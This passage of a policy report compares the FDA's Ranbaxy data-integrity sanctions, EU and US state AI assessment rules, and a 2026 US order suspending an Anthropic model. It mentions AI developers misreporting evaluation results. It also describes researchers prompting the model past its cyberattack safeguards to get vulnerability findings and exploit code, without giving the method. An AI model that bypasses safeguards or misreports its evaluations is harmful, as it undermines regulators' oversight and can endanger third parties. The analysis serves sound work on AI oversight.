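A commenter on the policy pointed out that a company that finds fraud in its own files has little reason to report it if the FDA is unlikely to find out. The FDA agreed that the problem was important but said it belonged in its policy on penalties. The Reserve Bank's quick response to ANZ, which had reported its own breach, had the same weakness.

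### Ranbaxy's refrigerated samples

Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian company, sold generic drugs in the United States. In February 2006, FDA inspectors at its plant in Paonta Sahib, northern India, found hundreds of drug samples in refrigerators. The samples were for stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. The company was supposed to store them at room temperature, or in harsher conditions that speed up ageing, and test them every few months. Cold usually slows a drug's decay, so refrigerating the samples could make a drug appear to last longer than it does.

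The FDA's later letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive (FDA, 2009) describes what the company's own checks then found. All 171 test reports that the company checked from the refrigerated samples had wrong dates. Staff had often run the tests labelled as three, six and nine months on the same day or within a few days of each other. An audit of 15 approved applications found 1,676 errors, an average of 112 each. In one pending application, a batch passed an impurity test in the original data but failed it in the corrected data.

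The FDA imposed its first major restriction on 16 September 2008, when it barred imports of drugs from Paonta Sahib, the nearby Batamandi unit and a plant at Dewas because all three had broken US manufacturing rules. This stopped commercial imports of 30 generic drugs. The agency applied the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib on 25 February 2009, three years after its inspectors had found the refrigerators. Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy’s Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, called this an "unusual step".

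The hold covered every application that contained data from Paonta Sahib and no others. Ranbaxy stressed in a statement that the policy did not apply to its other factories. This fallback was narrow, like the Reserve Bank's withdrawal of one of ANZ's accreditations, but its scope depended on where the data came from. A drug made in the United States therefore fell under the hold if its application used test results from Paonta Sahib.

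### What the 2012 consent decree added

The 1991 policy is only guidance, so the FDA cannot use it to force a company to hire auditors or correct its files. The government got those powers over Ranbaxy through a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The Justice Department filed it on 25 January 2012, almost three years after the hold began. By then investigators had found that Ranbaxy had also submitted results for test samples that did not exist, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Ranbaxy accepted the decree without admitting the allegations.

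The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) gave Ranbaxy 30 days to hire a data expert with no other financial ties to the company. The expert had to interview current and former staff, trace how the false data had arisen, and then audit the applications. The FDA had to approve the plans for both the investigation and the audit. The expert also had to report any dispute with Ranbaxy to the agency within 15 days and could meet officials without the company present. These terms partly address the concern that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them.

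Ranbaxy could avoid auditing a product by withdrawing its application within 90 days, but it could then never apply for that drug again or transfer the application to anyone else. In August 2012, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that the FDA had withdrawn 27 generic applications at Ranbaxy's request.

The decree also set a four-year deadline for the remaining audits. After that, Ranbaxy would lose any application still unaudited, including those for drugs the FDA had already approved. Under the 1991 policy, by contrast, an approved drug keeps its approval until the FDA acts against it.

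Other terms protected patients' access to cheap drugs. The first company to apply for a generic version of a drug can earn 180 days without competition from other generic makers, so an application on hold could keep rivals' copies off the market too. Ranbaxy gave up any claim to this exclusivity on three pending drugs, and agreed to lose it on others if it missed deadlines for completing their audits. The decree also excluded Ranbaxy's application for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, from the audits.

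FDA's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy* lists damages of up to $3 million for each untrue statement in a future application, capped at $30 million a year. Ranbaxy also had to set up an office to check all its applications before submission, whichever factory they came from.

In May 2013 a US subsidiary of Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, including making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $500 million in total to settle the criminal and civil cases, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

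The decree let the FDA extend its terms to more Ranbaxy factories. The FDA barred the Mohali plant from making drugs for the US market in September 2013 and the Toansa plant in January 2014, according to its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. Mohali got permission to resume in March 2017, but in 2023 its new owner, Sun Pharma, received another letter about non-compliance there. A fallback that covers only the source of the known false data can miss problems elsewhere in the company.

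### Why drugs already on sale stay there

On the day it imposed the hold, FDA (2009) said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy's drugs on the US market failed their quality specifications and had found no health risks from them. It advised patients to keep taking their medicines because stopping could harm them. The import ban already blocked new supplies from Paonta Sahib, so the advice mattered most for stock already in the country and for drugs made in the United States using data from the plant.

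The FDA can withdraw a marketed drug's approval or request a recall, but it decides case by case. It may also ask a company to retest a drug that is hard to make or whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

The FDA treats marketed drugs differently mainly because patients rely on them, but also because of concerns about supply. The staff procedures even let reviewers continue work on a new application under a hold if the drug is medically necessary or other companies cannot make enough of it. The law also makes it easier to delay a new drug than to remove one already on the market. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the agency can block it by doing nothing, but to withdraw an approval it has to follow formal procedures and justify its decision.

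The weakness is that the marketed drugs may depend on the same false data. The FDA's reassurance came on the same day as its letter about the 1,676 errors, all in applications it had already approved. The reassurance is partly reasonable, because officials can test a tablet's ingredients without trusting the manufacturer. But testing a new tablet cannot show whether it will still work after two years in storage, which Ranbaxy's stability data were supposed to show.

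The guilty plea doesn't establish how many of Ranbaxy's drugs were substandard either. The company admitted distributing adulterated drugs, but US law counts a drug as adulterated if the factory broke manufacturing rules, even if the drug itself is sound. Treating new drugs differently from marketed ones let the FDA act before it knew how many were substandard, but left patients with the uncertainty.

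### How long the hold can last

FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* records when the agency added and removed some of the companies under the policy, which also covers medical devices. The list's revision history gives both dates for four companies. FDA has never removed Ranbaxy's plant from the list.

| Company | Added | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Products | March 2004 | September 2005 | 1 year 6 months |
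| PLUS Orthopedics | April 2004 | September 2007 | 3 years 5 months |
| Applied Biotech | March 2005 | July 2010 | 5 years 4 months |
| Hill Dermaceuticals | October 2011 | December 2021 | 10 years 2 months |
| Ranbaxy, Paonta Sahib | February 2009 | still listed in August 2026 | more than 17 years |

Ranbaxy's entry may overstate the effect of the hold, because there may be few applications left to release. The decree required the company to deal with all the Paonta Sahib applications before the FDA would lift the hold, and any unaudited ones were due to lapse by 2016.

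The other entries still suggest that regaining trust takes years and that some companies never do. Eleven remain on the list, and the FDA believes five of those are out of business. The list doesn't show whether the hold ruined them or whether failing companies were more likely to falsify data.

The FDA has added nobody to the list since October 2011. Officials may be reluctant to use such a severe measure, but they also have alternatives. They dealt with the Mohali and Toansa plants through the decree and import restrictions instead.

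### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator would find the FDA's hold hard to copy unless developers needed approval before releasing a model. Under the MONITOR Act or a similar law, a regulator that caught a developer misreporting its test results could stop reviewing that developer's new models. Without such a law, it would need a separate power to order a deployment hold, and would probably have to justify each use.

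The regulator could set the limits of the freeze as the FDA did at Paonta Sahib. If one team or set of testing tools had produced the unreliable results, the freeze would cover every model whose safety assessment relied on them. Under the FDA's staff procedures, the agency should also not approve another company's application that relies on data under a hold until someone has replaced or audited the data. Many companies build products on AI models they did not develop, and some will rely on the developer's safety tests in the same way.

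An outside audit of an AI developer's past evaluations might be easier than the audit of Ranbaxy's drug tests. If the developer had kept a copy of the model and the test settings, an auditor could rerun the old tests and compare the scores, whereas nobody could recover true results from Ranbaxy samples that had spent months in a refrigerator. The auditor would still need to interview staff, since a rerun cannot reveal that the developer ran a test ten times and reported the best result.

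The time taken would be a much bigger problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 nine months later. Even the shortest stay in the table, 18 months, would have covered two such intervals. A freeze that long could push a developer out of the market, so a regulator would need deadlines for its own reviews as well as for the developer's repairs. The Ranbaxy decree set both kinds of deadline, and gave the FDA 60 days to respond to many of the company's submissions.

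The regulator would also need to allow safety fixes. During a hold, the FDA still processes label changes that protect patients, such as stronger warnings. These don't change the drug itself, but an update that makes an AI model refuse dangerous requests more often might also change what else the model can do, so someone would have to test the update first.

For models already in use, the regulator could review each one separately, starting with the most dangerous. The case for leaving them available in the meantime is weaker than for drugs. A patient who stops taking a heart medicine may die, whereas most users of an AI model could switch to another with some disruption. A bad drug also mostly harms the patient who takes it, but a cyberattack planned with an AI model may harm people who never used the model.

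A deployed model also changes in ways that a tablet does not. A drug company has to tell the FDA when it changes how it makes an approved drug, so the agency knows what it is reviewing. An AI developer may adjust a model's filters every week and connect it to new software, while users find new ways around its safeguards. An audit confirming that last year's evaluation was honest would not show that the model is safe today. The reviewer would have to retest the model with its current safeguards, and again whenever they changed. If a model failed, the developer could add safeguards while it made repairs, so customers would not lose access overnight as Anthropic's users did in June 2026.

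## What EU and US state AI laws put in place of self-assessment

EU and US state AI laws set in advance when a developer's own assessment is enough and when an outside assessor is needed, whereas the US drug regulator requires an outside audit of a company's files once it stops trusting the company's data. In the EU, this depends mainly on what the AI is for and whether the developer has followed a recognised technical standard. California leaves outside assessment voluntary, and Illinois will require it of every large developer from 2028.

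The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for *high-risk systems* and *general-purpose models*. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and border control, or safety parts in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models can do many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier developers fall mainly under the general-purpose rules, but the high-risk rules specify more exactly what replaces self-assessment.

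### Self-certification for companies that follow a standard

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must check that the system meets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most kinds of sensitive use, the provider does this through a procedure called *internal control*, with no outside examination of the system before it goes on sale. The provider checks its quality-management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

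Article 43 can impose a stricter procedure on biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. Their providers may use internal control only if they have applied *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a *notified body*, an outside certifier designated by a national authority. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, a provider needs the certifier if the standards do not exist, if it has applied none or only part of them, or if the EU has published them with a restriction. In the last case the certifier examines only the restricted part.

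The certifier reviews the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and runs its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and the certifier audits the provider periodically during that time.

This is the closest EU AI law comes to the bank formula, because a provider that departs from an accepted method loses the option of checking itself. But this rule applies whatever the provider's record, so a careless company can still check itself if it applies the standard. An official who distrusts one provider's internal control can order it to fix its product, but the Act has no procedure for moving that provider to outside certification. The Commission can require outside certification for a whole category of systems, and must consider whether certifiers have the capacity when it does.

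Article 43 could also send every biometric provider to a certifier at once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national arrangements for certification were late. If the standards and the substitute specifications are still missing when the biometric rules begin on 2 December 2027, no provider will be able to use internal control. Certification would then be the normal route instead of the exception, while many certifiers were still new to the work.

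For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the same regulation lets certifiers already approved under certain EU product-safety laws also assess the AI in those products, if they have passed checks on their independence and competence. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. The permission does not cover biometric systems, which the Act lists separately.

### Overruling a provider that calls its system low-risk

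The EU AI Act lets a provider avoid the high-risk rules for a system on the sensitive list if the provider concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human to assess. The exemption never covers a system that builds profiles of people. The provider must write down its reasons before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database.

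Article 80 lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, overrule that conclusion. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the provider is wrong, it evaluates the system against the conditions for the exemption. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the full rules and may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can then restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

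If a company says its software only converts job applications into a common format, but the authority finds that it also scores the applicants, the company must set up risk management, logging and human oversight for a product that employers already use. These are substantial changes, and the Act guarantees no minimum period for making them.

Even after an authority rejects a company's view of how risky its product is, the fallback leaves most of the judgement with the company. Hiring software is not biometric, so the provider would use internal control to certify that it now met the high-risk rules.

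Article 80 also depends on an authority noticing the problem. The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register an exempted system, but the entry no longer includes the provider's short summary of its reasons. Officials can still demand the full written assessment, but they have less information for deciding which providers to ask.

### When a certifier loses its designation

EU law gives certifiers a revocable permission, which it does not give AI developers. A national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a certifier's designation, and Article 36 sets out what then happens to the certificates the certifier has issued.

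When a certifier chooses to stop work, its certificates can stay valid for nine months if another certifier agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The new certifier must complete a full assessment in that time before issuing its own certificates, according to the text on myctrl.tools. A certifier that plans to stop work must warn its clients at least a year ahead.

If the authority withdraws the certifier's designation, the certificates again last nine months on two conditions, except for any that should not have been issued, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The authority in the provider's home country must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another certifier must take immediate responsibility for them and finish its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. Because that assessment may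 finish after the certificates expire, the home-country authority can extend them three months at a time, up to a limit of 12 months.

The EU took these terms almost unchanged from Article 46 of its 2017 regulation on medical devices. A hospital may depend on a device whose maker did nothing wrong, and withdrawing it because of the certifier's failings could harm patients. The rule treats the assessor's faults separately from the product's, and it shows that AI law can include a fixed transition period.

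Medical devices also show how the arrangement can fail. Makers of older devices had to get new certificates under the 2017 regulation by May 2024, but there were too few certifiers. In March 2023 the EU gave most makers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. An AI provider whose certifier lost its designation during a similar shortage might find nobody to take over its certificate, and could then lose the right to sell a sound product.

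### General-purpose models outside the code of practice

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has *systemic risk*, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US FRONTIER Act. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands if the Commission finds the argument poorly supported. The presumption resembles a conservative default tier because officials can apply it without proving that a model is dangerous.

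But this tier also consists largely of self-assessment duties. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An AI provider that loses its argument about systemic risk must therefore do more self-assessment, unlike a bank that must return to the formula.

A provider can use the EU's code of practice to show that it meets these duties, but the code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which would give the provider a presumption of compliance. The EU's amending regulation confirms that codes carry no such presumption. It also replaced the Commission's power to formally approve a code with a duty to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

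Under Article 55, a provider that neither follows the code nor meets a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In guidelines published that month, the Commission suggested that a company outside the code compare its own measures with the code's. It also warned that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials know less about its practices.

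The difference between signing and not signing the code is therefore modest. A non-signatory has the same legal duties but has to explain more and faces closer attention. The code also doesn't work like a permission, since companies choose whether to sign it and the Commission can investigate a signatory without expelling it first.

The Commission can demand documents from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has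 found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Together, these articles provide for outside assessment, added safeguards and a deployment hold. But they don't specify which failing leads to which measure, so a developer can't calculate the consequences of losing the Commission's trust the way a bank can calculate its standardised capital. Before requesting any measure, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. In practice, a negotiated plan may often replace an assessment the Commission doesn't trust.

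The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office similar powers over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The office can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover or income. If the company does not comply, the office can also recover the full cost of supervising it. This could remove one reason for a regulator to end its checks early, which is having to bear their cost, as the FAA did at Boeing.

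### Dates, older systems and enforcement

The July 2026 regulation delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed sensitive uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | duties of general-purpose model providers, rules on certifiers |
| 2 August 2026 | the Commission's powers to evaluate models, request measures and fine providers |
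| 2 August 2027 | duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules for the listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

General-purpose models already on sale had two years to comply. Except for those intended for public authorities, high-risk systems already on sale are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling copies of the same type and model afterward.

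A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without ever meeting the high-risk rules, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to comply at once. This gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline and delay improvements afterwards. It also limits Article 80, because reclassifying an old, unchanged system as high-risk would not subject it to those rules. The exemption may not last long for AI software, which developers update often, although the Act leaves room for argument about which changes are significant.

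Nobody has yet tested these substitutes in practice. Authorities cannot enforce the high-risk rules before December 2027. The Commission has had its full powers over models only since August 2026, and by early December it did not appear to have announced any decision to restrict or recall one.

### California's move from a legal shield to voluntary audits

An early draft of California's SB 813 came closer to the banking arrangement than the EU Act does. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms to certify AI developers and their products, audit the developers, and withdraw certification from systems that fell short. According to Pillsbury, certification would have provided an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim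 even if the injured person proves everything they allege.

That draft had all the parts of a revocable permission, since a developer could have earned a legal defence, a named body could have removed it, and ordinary liability would then have applied. The cost of losing the defence would have been very hard to predict, because the developer would have paid nothing until someone sued and could then have paid billions. Private certifiers competing for developers' business might also have hesitated to withdraw a certificate.

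By June 2026 the bill no longer included the legal shield. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a seven-member commission would write two sets of standards, one for judging whether a system met state law and one for judging whether it went well beyond the legal minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI across medicine, finance, transport and every other field.

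Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, the state's Government Operations Agency, rather than a commission, will convene working groups and decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations. The framework takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

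If one of these organisations loses its designation, the developers it has audited face few consequences. The text reproduced by GovBuddy doesn't specify whether earlier audits remain valid, who should repeat them or how quickly. Since the audits are voluntary, no developer would have to stop work. If a developer relied on an old audit in court, a plaintiff could presumably point out that the state had since withdrawn the auditor's designation. The EU's nine-month rule would be a useful model if California ever made audits compulsory.

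A separate law, AB 1405, has more serious consequences for the auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines covered audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry and therefore the right to do this work, whereas losing the SB 813 designation only removes a mark of expertise. The agency can also refer the auditor to the attorney general.

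### Illinois and the audit that everyone must have

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have done the same, but legislators removed the requirement before passing it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to write a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

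The audits apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors can see any material they reasonably need. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that two state authorities can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Those authorities (the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency) also enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

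Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is accurate but incomplete. The law mainly requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit. The developer also still estimates how dangerous its own model is.

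Once every large developer has an annual audit, threatening a developer that misreports its tests with the same audit would change nothing. A fallback would have to go further than the routine audit, as the court order against the drugmaker Ranbaxy did when it put the company's audit under the FDA's supervision. For an AI developer, the regulator could choose the assessor and have it rerun the dangerous-capability tests as well as check the paperwork.

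Some proposals would make outside assessment routine. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computation threshold, and that the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. Because rules like these would already require outside assessment, the main fallbacks left would be added safeguards and a deployment hold.

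If all developers had annual audits, a legislature could later permit those with several clean audits to have one every two years, and return them to annual audits if they misreported anything. That change would be small enough for officials to impose without much hesitation. Regular audits would also help assessors hire and train staff before a regulator needed them in an emergency.

### Too few assessors

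A fallback that relies on outside assessors fails if none are available, and there appears to be no published count of the organisations that can evaluate a frontier model. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and too few resources for complex audits. Their members would face the audits, which gave the groups a reason to overstate the problem. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the letter, also concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

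Developers' reports on their models give a rough idea of how many outside testers there are. In 2025 the testers they named included the non-profit METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the British and American government institutes. Several of these specialise, SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity, so a regulator seeking help with one danger may have only two or three to choose from. Large accounting firms could check whether a company followed its procedures, but finding out whether a model can help build a weapon takes different skills.

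Suppose all 12 companies with safety frameworks needed an annual audit and six qualified assessors could each do two a year. Routine audits would take up all their time, and twice-yearly audits would need double the capacity. If a regulator revoked one developer's permission to assess itself, the fuller assessment would have to wait or displace another company's audit. The assessor that last approved the developer should not do that assessment, because it would be judging its own earlier conclusions.

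The EU's code of practice commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, but exempts those that search early and cannot find a qualified one. An exempt company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is sensible in a voluntary code, but it would be circular as a fallback, because the company whose judgement was in doubt would again be assessing its own risks.

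Rules that protect auditors' independence can make the shortage worse. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters, the enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and from having interests that would impair their objectivity. The looser rule leaves more people eligible in a field where experts often move between AI companies and the bodies that test them. It also lets an auditor accept a job with a company days after finishing a favourable report on it, unless the agency decides that the relationship had already compromised the audit.

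Payment causes a similar problem, because Article 43 of the EU Act normally lets a provider choose the notified body it pays. The article, as reproduced by Springlex, makes an exception for systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which a public authority certifies instead. Extending that exception to developers that have lost a regulator's trust would remove the commercial tie, but the authority would then need its own specialists. Even running a registry, without evaluating any models, costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the state agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme.

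Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI proposes paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that their income doesn't depend on the developer's approval. An evaluator funded this way could report that a developer's assessment was wrong without losing its main client. The framework also proposes support for new organisations that want to become evaluators, and few limits on what evaluators can publish.

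## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The European Commission does not appear to have used its power to recall AI models, but in June 2026 the US government took a released model out of use without a law written for that purpose. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.

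The order was an export control, a legal limit on sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners. It did not revoke a self-assessment permission, because Anthropic had none. But Anthropic had judged Fable 5's safeguards strong enough for public release, and the government overrode that judgement. The case is also the clearest example so far of a deployment hold on a model already in use, and of added safeguards replacing the hold.

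### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public, with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) give the main dates.

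| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the directive and disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | the government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | the government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, a notice that one company now needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a regulation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

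The requirement applied "until further notice" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Six days later, four members of Congress wrote to ask the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Unlike a bank whose trading desk has failed a test, Anthropic had to negotiate to learn the criteria.

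### A legal basis that no court tested

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used them to restrict citizens of every foreign country, including allies, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

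It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

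The department's best reply may be that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means questioning it many thousands of times and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answers.

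Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The lawsuit could have settled whether the order was lawful, but an 18-day hold can easily end before a judge rules on it, so a company may never find out.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter did not go through the review by other departments that a licence application would. He said the law did not require this review.

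### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The letter to Anthropic did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly claimed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control as a last resort when it refused. Kessler later denied that the department had acted on a phone call and said it had evaluated the risks itself. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does that kind of work.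 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he shared the administration's concern, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. It argued that new releases would almost stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

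Anthropic's later tests further supported the argument. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

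Anthropic was right to compare Fable 5 with other models, because suspending one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. An attacker could have used the same technique on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability might have mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to the Mythos models. The government does not appear to have published any evidence against this.

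The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique got the model to answer requests within this margin but did not unlock its dangerous abilities. An official who sees the model do something Anthropic meant to block cannot easily tell whether the safeguards failed only within the margin or failed to contain a dangerous ability.

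Anthropic has proposed a way to do so and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first. A regulator could use such a scale to decide in advance which findings justify a hold, although each score would involve more judgement than counting a trading desk's bad days. The developer should not score bypasses of its own model.

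It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic had a chance to repair the model first. The members of Congress asked the department this, but there appears to be no public answer. If Sacks is right, the government asked for a repair before it imposed the fallback, much as regulators do under the EU's insurance rules.

The government's relations with Anthropic also raised doubts about its motives. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to provide a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but outsiders have little to check the decision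 against when an official can suspend one company's product by letter, without a published standard.

### What customers and defenders lost

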